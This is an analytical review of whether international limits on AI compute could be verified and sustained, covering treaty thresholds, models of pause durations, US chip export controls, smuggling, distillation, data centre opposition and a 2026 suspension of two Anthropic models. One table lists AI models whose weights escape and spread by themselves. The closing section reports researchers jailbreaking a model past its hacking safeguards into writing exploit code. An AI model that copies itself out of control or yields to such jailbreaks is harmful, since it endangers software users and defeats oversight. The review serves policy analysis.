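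AI Frontiers therefore separates technology from political will too neatly, because verification has to satisfy a rival, and the rival decides what is sufficient. The parties to an AI agreement would have to settle on the smallest secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how reliably and quickly they must detect it. Opponents could present any conceivable way of cheating as proof that the agreement was unverifiable. Inspectors would also have to find a forbidden run early, because they could not stop it once someone had trained and copied the model.

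Governments could reduce the uncertainty before they negotiate. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley wants a much faster equivalent for AI, in which laboratories, chip makers and government agencies would test what each method can detect, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Anthropic has promised to help with such research, and AI Frontiers proposes using human inspectors while it is under way. A lack of political will for a slowdown is a poor reason to delay unofficial exercises, since they could begin without any agreement.

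## Whether the ability to impose limits is running out

Even if inspectors could enforce a limit today, they might not be able to in five years. Two papers examine how feasibility depends on time. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of MIRI (not the Matthew Barnett of the 2023 debate) asks how governments could lose their chance to start restraining AI. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long a pause could hold once it had begun.

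### Ways to lose the option

Barnett assumes a regime like the MIRI draft treaty and identifies fifteen developments, in four groups, that would stop it from working. He also rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking hardware | Developers learn to defeat chip monitoring | Too many existing chips go missing; too many factories make new ones | |
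| Thresholds losing their effect | | Developers can train across small sites; limits on research fail | Algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI that need far less compute |
| Dangerous models | | | A developer trains one; its weights get out; it spreads by itself |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody will punish cheating | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries | |

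Barnett says most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. But the absolute number of missing chips matters more than their share. If the previous section's hypothetical stock of 10 million chips grew to 40 million, auditors who still missed 1 percent would lose track of 400,000 chips instead of 100,000.

Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to police small clusters as well as large ones, because a trained model can run on a few chips. Deleting the model would not reassure anyone, because a company that destroyed every copy would have no way to prove it. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. Barnett's definition of "dangerous" includes models that could substantially help to build a catastrophic successor, so an AI that automated AI research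 could qualify before it was capable of much direct harm.

Three of the four developments Barnett calls reversible are political. On his account, leaders can change their minds about inspections, but nobody can undo the publication of a training method. People who call a cap infeasible often hold nearly the opposite view, treating politics as the fixed obstacle and technology as something engineers can sort out. In the terms of the opening section, obstacles that are soft today could become hard.

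The ratings are his own judgements, and some are debatable. He rates company influence as "reversible", which looks optimistic given that he thinks AI companies may use their own systems to turn public opinion against restraint.

### What a fixed threshold permits over time

Algorithmic progress is the easiest of these developments to quantify. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Carlsmith's estimate that it halves every eight months is equivalent to a factor of about 2.8 a year, just below that range.

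Suppose governments ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and never change the limit. The table shows how much compute it would take today to match the largest permitted run in later years. It also shows how many chips a developer would need in those years to match the hypothetical frontier model from the opening section, which was trained on 35,000 chips for 100 days.

| Years from now | Permitted run is worth (3-fold) | Chips to match the frontier model (3-fold) | Permitted run is worth (60-fold) | Chips to match the frontier model (60-fold) |
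| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 35,000 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 35,000 |
| 1 | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 11,700 | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 580 |
| 2 | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3,900 | 3.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 10 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1,300 | 2.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> | Less than 1 |

At the slow rate, the ban would still limit capability after three years, because a legal training run would take about four years and four months to match the frontier model, which used 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At the fast rate, it would take 14 months. To keep the permitted capability constant, governments would have to divide the threshold each year by the annual rate of improvement. After two years at the fast rate, the threshold would be 2.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP.

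The clusters that inspectors must find also get smaller. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered. If the compute needed to match the frontier model fell 3-fold a year, it would take seven years before 16 H100s could match it in 100 days of training. At 60-fold a year, it would take less than two years. Governments could respond by lowering the 16-chip limit, capping the memory of unregistered clusters, or asking internet providers to look for traffic from training runs spread across many locations. Each step would intrude on more people. Barnett thinks limits based on compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

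The fast rate is probably too pessimistic for a treaty already in force. The historical estimates come from years when developers could test ideas on ever larger clusters, and a ban would stop that. Many improvements also help only at large scale, so they would do little for someone with 16 chips. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario, discussed below, estimated that around 90 percent of improvements are of this kind. But nothing slows research before a treaty exists, and people will still know whatever they discovered in the meantime when it starts.

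### Plan A

Gan's paper is meant as a test for Plan A, a proposal that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out on 9 July 2026. The group, headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, was already known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the race to superintelligence ends badly. Plan A is also a year-by-year story, but the group offers it primarily as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

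In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. Companies keep developing AI at a controlled pace until 2035, when their systems match the best human experts. Frontier development then pauses until 2040 while those systems work on safety.

In *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains how the deal would work. The two countries would jointly control new chips, trace an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move those to data centres that the other country's auditors could inspect. AI research would be public.

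Alexander gives three reasons why the deal could not last forever. Arms agreements tend to collapse, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country might have hidden the missing 1.5 percent of chips, which the AI Futures Project thinks could produce a decisive military AI after somewhat more than a decade. Ordinary progress would eventually let someone train a dangerous model on the kind of hardware a university owns. The last two reasons are versions of Barnett's worry.

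### How a pause could run out of time

Gan adds a mechanism that operates much sooner. His model has a leader and a follower, and the follower advances in two ways. It does its own research at speed *a*, and each month it closes a fraction *δ* of the gap by picking up what the leader has discovered. In the simplest version, if the leader stops when the gap is *G*, the follower draws level after

*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months.

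As the follower runs out of things to copy, it depends more on its own research, which is slower. It therefore closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. A leader six months ahead can stop for 12 months before it loses its lead.

If both countries stop, the gap between them stays the same. But Plan A freezes capabilities while the supply of chips keeps growing, because companies still want chips to serve customers. Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that waits longer to cheat therefore has the same capabilities but more compute when it starts.

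| Month in which the follower starts cheating | Months until it draws level |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

The right-hand column is also the time the leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

In Gan's main example, each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause and 1 from a race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, and 1 if it does, because both are then back in a race. If the chance of being caught in time is *c*, a cheating country gets 3.2(1 − *c*) + *c* on average, which is less than it would get from the pause once *c* reaches about 32 percent.

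If monitoring turns up evidence at random, at an average rate of *m* findings a month, the chance of catching a cheat within *w* months is 1 − *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>. That chance reaches 32 percent when *mw* is 0.383, so a shorter *w* requires a higher *m*. Each country loses 27*m* from monitoring and gains 1.5 by avoiding a race, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.056. The shortest workable *w* is therefore 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, both countries would rather race than accept enough monitoring.

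If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would need a window of 13.8 months. The window is only 12 months even in the first month, so the countries could never support the agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.4 months would be enough, and cooperation would last through month 31.8. Gan's model stops applying at that point because the pause in the example is due to end after 36 months, so a country that cheated would have too little time left to catch up. The calculation therefore doesn't show that the agreement would fail after month 31.8.

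A 32 percent chance of discovery also means that a cheater would go undetected 68 percent of the time. The risk of being caught may be enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a government that expected to lose everything would surely want better odds of detection.

### What the dates depend on

Gan does not estimate how long a real treaty would last. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and he chose *a* and *δ* to fit them. The catch-up time for a halted leader is therefore an assumption of the model, not a result. He also uses the project's figures of 18 months for AI, at full speed, to go from automating software engineering for AI to outdoing human experts in every field, and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. The payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute are his own assumptions. He says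 that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control.

He does vary many of them.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
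| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

If compute grows while capabilities stay frozen, a rival that cheats later will catch up faster. This holds whatever numbers are put into the model, so it is more certain than any of the dates. How much it matters depends on what counts as winning. Gan treats catching up with the paused leader as a decisive success. But in his own calibration, a leader that paused for the full 36 months while its rival cheated would still be the first to reach AI that outperforms experts in every field, in month 39.6. Cheating is worthwhile only if the rival can use a temporary lead, perhaps for a cyberattack or a military threat.

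The main example also fits Plan A badly. Because Plan A makes research public, China would have nearly caught up by the time of the pause, and agreements between equals end sooner. If a country needed a 12-month lead to gain a decisive advantage over an equal, Gan's model would support cooperation only until month 12.4. But under Plan A, compute grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year in the late 2030s, against 4 in Gan's example. At that slower rate, his formula for equal rivals has cooperation lasting until about month 31. If the cost of monitoring were also halved, the agreement would last all five years. Whether Plan A would fail in the model therefore depends on how much monitoring costs, which nobody knows.

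### Freezing chips or freezing methods

Tom Davidson had raised a similar problem in July 2026, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, the world's compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make runaway self-improvement about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, self-improvement that would have taken a year could take two weeks, and by 2040 it could take less than a day.

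Plan A would let each side destroy the other's compute if the other cheated. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and every chip would need regular encrypted permission from the rival country to keep running. Davidson doubts that a government would do this. If America cheated, China could destroy the American data centres only by losing its own, and a few days' hesitation might be too long. In Gan's model, the country that discovers cheating responds more mildly, by resuming development, but this threat can also lack credibility. At the level of danger in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can then be sustained until month 10.4.

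Davidson would rather ban new chips and data centres at first and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. If compute didn't grow, the time limit Gan describes would no longer apply, because a secret programme would take as long to catch up in the third year as in the first. Governments could also change course later, since it is far easier to build data centres than to persuade anyone to destroy them. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* concedes that a version like this would be more enforceable. A member of the Lightcone team, which helped to produce the scenario, thinks restricting the supply of compute could often gain 15 to 30 years on its own.

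But better software gradually weakens Barnett's thresholds, and it leaks to hidden projects more easily than hardware does. Davidson acknowledges the leaks and suggests favouring methods that work only on very large clusters. Plan A avoids the problem by holding back new methods, but it lets the stock of chips grow. The MIRI draft restricts both methods and chips, which addresses both problems but requires tracking researchers as well as hardware. A treaty that relaxes one of these limits to win support will therefore not last as long unless it tightens the other.

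### Urgency as a form of pressure

One can reasonably suspect that warnings about time running out to impose limits are mainly a way to hurry people. Barnett works for an organisation that wants a halt. He says there are no clear points of no return, and that governments should therefore act before they have clear evidence. That advice would have sounded just as good in 2023, and it will in 2030 unless a catastrophe happens first. He also gives no date after which he would be proved wrong.

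How much this matters depends on what he is asking for. He recommends five things:

- tracking existing chips, with location devices in new ones and fewer direct sales to small buyers
- keeping chipmaking concentrated in a few places
- developing ways to monitor what chips are doing
- making companies report capabilities, incidents and chip stocks, and protecting whistleblowers
- talking to China, including about where the main data centres are

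None of these would stop development. Barnett calls the costs "relatively small" but gives no figures. For comparison, Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, put the first verification hardware for Plan A at single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre. Other drawbacks are harder to quantify. Universities and start-ups would find it harder to own chips. Export controls on chipmaking machines reduce sales for the firms that make them and antagonise China, whose cooperation Barnett's plan needs.

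The measures work like insurance. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that governments will one day want a strict limit, and that preparing now makes the limit 10 percentage points more likely to work. Preparation is then worth 1 percent of the value of a working limit, which is a great deal to anyone who thinks the limit might prevent a catastrophe and almost nothing to someone who is sure no limit will ever be needed. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, falls between these positions. It wants Congress to sustain American leadership in AI, but it also recommends creating "option value" for international cooperation and working with China to prepare verification measures.

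Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that the US government could require American companies to slow down today with essentially no further preparation. If they are right, time is running out mostly for limits that rivals can verify. Warning that time is running out can also backfire because, as Barnett notes, a state that expects a ban might stockpile chips.

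The better reply to the suspicion is to say what would count as evidence. Auditors could try to account for every AI chip in one cooperative country. If the number of missing chips grew each year relative to the number needed for a dangerous training run, the ability to impose limits would be shrinking. Researchers with 16 H100s could try every year to match a frontier model from two years earlier. If they consistently fell far short, that would suggest that most algorithmic progress does need large clusters, and that Barnett worries too much about small ones. Governments could also count the factories able to make AI chips, and compare the largest training run across scattered sites with the largest at a single site.

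Some of these measures could improve. Monitoring devices that survived attacks by a determined government would widen the window for imposing limits. Barnett's account tends to underplay this possibility because he is listing ways to lose that window. The window would effectively close if anyone could download a catastrophically dangerous model and run it on an unregistered cluster. AI that automates AI research is the hardest case to judge, because the evidence would first appear inside companies. Without a duty to report, governments might not learn that such a system existed until it had begun work on its successor.

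## What export controls and data centre bans show about limiting compute

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and American towns, counties and states have tried to stop or delay data centres. The export controls are meant to keep China behind in AI while American companies carry on, and most opponents of data centres care about water, noise and electricity bills, so neither effort aims to limit AI worldwide. But both show what happens when governments try to limit compute that companies badly want.

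### Four years of chip controls

American officials began by restricting the machines that make chips. Feith (2026), a former Trump administration official, testified to the Senate in *AI and the American Dream* that they have worked with the Dutch government since 2019 to keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet equipment out of China. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to advanced AI chips and more equipment, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised those rules a year later. The policy has since changed direction more than once.

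| Date | What the American government did | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Required licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Changed the performance thresholds and covered more items | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Blocked the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules | Tighter |
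| May 2025 | Stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Allowed the H20 again | Looser |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Opened the way for sales of the stronger H200 | Looser |
| May 2026 | Told exporters that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still need licences | Tighter |
| November 2026 | Restricted data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

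The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for H200 sales to China with case-by-case review. A seller must show that American customers won't have to wait for chips, and can ship China no more than half as many as it ships to American customers. China had received no H200s by April, which Feith thinks may reflect Beijing's resistance as much as American discipline. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the bureau's head pressed staff to approve sales faster.

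The November rule deals with rented chips. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre, or a group of linked ones, will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

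At the speed assumed for the MIRI draft treaty, 760 H100s would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 15 days but need more than four years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. The rule therefore resembles a compute threshold that applies to only some countries' companies. A Chinese company could presumably stay below it by renting from several unconnected providers, though it would have to train across scattered sites.

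Feith had complained in June that officials had known about remote access for years without acting. The rule on remote access came out days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over personal relationships, including one with an executive at Megaspeed, a cloud company suspected of sending chips to China. But Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule is 132 pages long, so officials had probably begun writing it before the scandal, which probably affected mainly its timing. Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

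### How much compute China has

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to customs records summarised in *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two independent estimates of China's total, one based on supply and the other on demand. Both are roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though their stated accuracy is only to within a factor of ten.

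Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, while Nvidia makes the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's best chip does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can, because it lacks the Dutch machines.

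High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, is currently the tighter limit. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Huawei's processors a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. But those processors would be of little use for AI without suitable memory. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. One analyst's teardown of Huawei's main 2025 chip found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies, so some apparently domestic production depended on foreign parts that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled.

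The controls explain only part of the gap, because American companies also have far more money to spend on chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. China would therefore probably have less compute than the United States even if it could buy chips freely.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's compute at the time. The researchers used two methods. They added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. They also multiplied the number of black-market sellers in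 China by their likely sales, which gave 700,000.

The two methods agree fairly well, but both involve a lot of guesswork. Nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and the researchers allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. They based their central guess of about 25 percent partly on research on tax evasion. Trade records offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

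Two cases account for most of the chips in the allegations. In one, American prosecutors charged several people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, over a scheme to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers. In the other, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

These estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies use over the internet. A Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, had remote access to around 2,300 leading chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Even if each was no better than an H100, that is three times the new threshold. Much larger companies do this too. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in South-East Asia. For about a year, some Chinese companies'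 foreign subsidiaries could apparently even buy Nvidia's newest chips outright, because the Trump administration had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration had moved the earlier restrictions on such purchases into that rule.

### One record, two readings

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that under the controls, capability "migrated rather than disappeared". Its example is SMIC, which within a year was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes a similar case, citing the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in late 2024 and early 2025. It puts the cost to chip and equipment companies at hundreds of billions of dollars, and notes that China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals. It also argues that the controls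 obstruct international agreement on AI safety, which would be a serious drawback for anyone who favours coordinated restraint.

Defenders of the controls accept many of the same facts. Feith sees large-scale smuggling and Chinese complaints about shortages as signs of "a policy that is biting", since people don't smuggle what they can easily buy or make. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and says that Chinese laboratories stay close behind through talent, loopholes and distillation. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in this view.

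Each side can explain almost any single event in a way that fits its view. If Chinese models improve, a sceptic can say that the export controls failed, while a defender can say that chips got past them. Some measurements could distinguish between these explanations better than single events do.

| Measurement | Expected if capability moved elsewhere | Expected if the controls slowed China | Evidence so far |
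| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's share of new compute | Recovers as Huawei and smugglers fill the gap | Stays low | About 10 percent since 2022 |
| Price of restricted chips in China | Near the maker's price | Well above it | Perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price |
| Hardware used to train leading Chinese models | Increasingly Chinese | Still mostly foreign | Still largely foreign |
| Chinese models' lag behind American ones | Stays short or shrinks | Grows | Several months, with no clear growth |

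Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that developers used Western chips to train over 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024. The sample includes models released before the controls, but the training in South-East Asia suggests that developers still prefer Western chips.

The first three rows favour the defenders and the last favours the sceptics, most likely because the controls have reduced China's compute by much more than they have reduced the quality of its best models. A developer can train one strong model on a small share of a country's chips. A shortage does more to limit running many experiments or serving hundreds of millions of users. Better methods and distillation also let a follower achieve more with less compute.

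The November rule is a fairly good test of the export controls. If Chinese laboratories depend on rented American chips, and officials enforce the rule, their models should fall further behind over the next year or two. If the lag stays the same while the supply of rented and smuggled chips clearly shrinks, defenders of the controls will find it hard to keep blaming loopholes.

### What the controls imply for a treaty

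The smuggled chips amount to about 3 percent of the world's AI compute, twice the share that Plan A estimates would remain hidden under its deal. Linked together, 660,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in less than two days, although in reality the chips are spread among many buyers. On these figures, export controls as they have worked so far would let through far too many chips to enforce the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

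But the controls test chip tracking under unfavourable conditions. They have operated without a global registry of chips, and the Chinese government has no reason to help. Selling smuggled chips isn't illegal in China, whereas if China had joined a treaty, its own police would be looking for them. Feith also describes weak enforcement by the United States, which is on track to add fewer companies to its restricted list in 2026 than in any other year of the past decade. A rule that would have covered the listed companies' subsidiaries lapsed after Beijing threatened retaliation.

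The record supports a limited version of the defenders' second claim, that governments can control the supply of chips. The ban on selling extreme ultraviolet machines to China has worked best, because only ASML makes them and they are hard to copy. Controls on other chipmaking equipment are looser, and Feith says that China still buys huge amounts of it from American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers. Finished chips are easier to move, but a state can still make them scarce and expensive for a rival. The main weakness has been the American government's failure to keep to one policy, which is a matter of political feasibility.

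### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects its answers and reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but American companies object when rivals use thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill theirs.

Limits on chips barely affect this step because it takes relatively little compute. Suppose a developer already has a model with 1 trillion parameters and trains it on 10 billion tokens of a rival's answers (an invented amount). By the rule of thumb in the opening section, this takes 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 10<sup>10</sup>, or 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which is 1/2,000 of the compute used to train the hypothetical frontier model. The MIRI draft would allow this much further training of an existing model. But the developer first needs a decent model to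 improve, and producing one still takes a lot of compute.

The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Reuters (2026) reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks that July. They have a point, since the practice is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competitors.

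Nobody has a good measure of how much distillation helps Chinese developers. One unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic takes a position between these. Its head of national security testified in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) that distillation helps Chinese laboratories compensate for their shortage of compute, and the company's later paper gives similar weight to smuggled and rented chips. To settle the question, researchers could train two copies of the same model, one with a rival's outputs and one without, and compare them. Chinese developers could do this easily but have little reason to publish the results.

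Distillation is a bigger problem for export controls than for a worldwide cap. Under export controls, American developers keep training better models, which Chinese developers can copy to catch up. If everyone stopped training stronger models, distillation could spread the abilities of existing ones but would be a poor way to go beyond them.

### Stopping data centres

Opponents of data centres have had more direct success than most campaigners for a pause. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, found that local opposition helped to block $18 billion of American projects and delay $46 billion worth between May 2024 and March 2025. In the following three months, it counted 20 blocked or delayed projects worth $98 billion. The news site Heatmap found at least 25 cancellations after local opposition in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024. The cancelled projects would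 have drawn 4.7 gigawatts, enough to run between 3 and 4 million H100s, which is more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the AI compute in China.

The totals probably exaggerate the effect, because developers might never have built some of the announced projects in full, a delay may last only a few months, and opposition is often one cause among several. But the totals are still large enough to show that residents can stop some of the world's richest companies from building in a particular place.

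The campaigns have mostly been about local harms. Heatmap found that water was the most common complaint, and residents also worry about electricity prices, noise and the loss of farmland. This focus helps to explain why the opposition crosses party lines. In Data Center Watch's first study, 55 percent of the local politicians found opposing projects were Republicans and 45 percent were Democrats. Companies can also win over residents concerned about local harms without building less. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to pay electricity rates high enough to cover its data centres' costs and to replenish more water than it uses, but these measures would not address fears of superintelligence.

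Many towns and counties have passed moratoria on data centres, usually to allow time to write planning rules. States have found it harder to pass them. Maine's legislature voted in April 2026 to pause large data centres until late 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill after legislators declined to exempt a project at a former paper mill. She supported a pause in principle, so the dispute was partly about jobs in the mill's town.

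The national proposal differs in mentioning the dangers of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 to halt construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed safeguards covering safety, jobs, and the environment. It would also restrict chip exports to countries without comparable protections, to stop companies from building abroad instead. The bill had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress, and the Trump administration wanted data centres built faster.

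### Blocked projects and total compute

Some blocked projects have moved only a short distance. Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large project in August 2025, and the developer pursued it outside the city with a design that used less water. Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, that autumn, then won approval for a big expansion in nearby Mount Pleasant. Developers have dropped other projects, so these examples don't show how much of the blocked capacity eventually gets built elsewhere.

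Total compute has kept growing quickly despite export controls and data centre bans. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, if opponents permanently blocked a third of all new capacity worldwide and none of it was built elsewhere instead, new capacity would reach any given level only about five months later. To keep slowing growth, they would have to block a larger share every year.

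Voters therefore have some power over data centres. The claim that the public cannot stop the growth of compute is closer to the truth if it refers only to local action, because a council can refuse a building but can't stop a company from putting the same chips in another county. A national moratorium would prevent this within the United States, where most AI compute is, and export controls could limit construction abroad. Congress has the legal power to impose both. But many people who oppose a data centre near their homes might accept one in another state, so the local campaigns are weak evidence that a national majority would vote to stop building them.

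## The 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the American government restricted two finished Anthropic models, and within hours they were offline around the world. Limits on chips, by contrast, take months or years to affect the models that companies can build.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block help with hacking, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to selected organisations for defending software. At 5.21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence to export either model anywhere or to give any foreign national access, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being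 diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

The order left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it cut off everyone from both and kept its older models available. Shutting off all access took a few hours, but the narrower limit the government had asked for was technically infeasible at such short notice. With more time, Anthropic could presumably have built identity checks.

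Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Officials separately told Anthropic about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

The two sides disagreed about how serious this was (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later reported that several weaker models could also find them, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same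 exploit code.

Those tests are Anthropic's own, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre judged its safeguards to be extraordinarily strong both before and after the incident. That judgment is hard to reconcile with an emergency order from the same department.

### An untested legal power

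Lutnick relied on two existing powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Commerce Department can also send a company a private letter saying that it needs a licence because an export might reach foreign military intelligence. Neither power required public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told Congress that these letters don't need approval from other departments, S&P Global (2026) reports.

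These powers probably do not extend that far. A Fable 5 user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but not the model's weights. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked this power.

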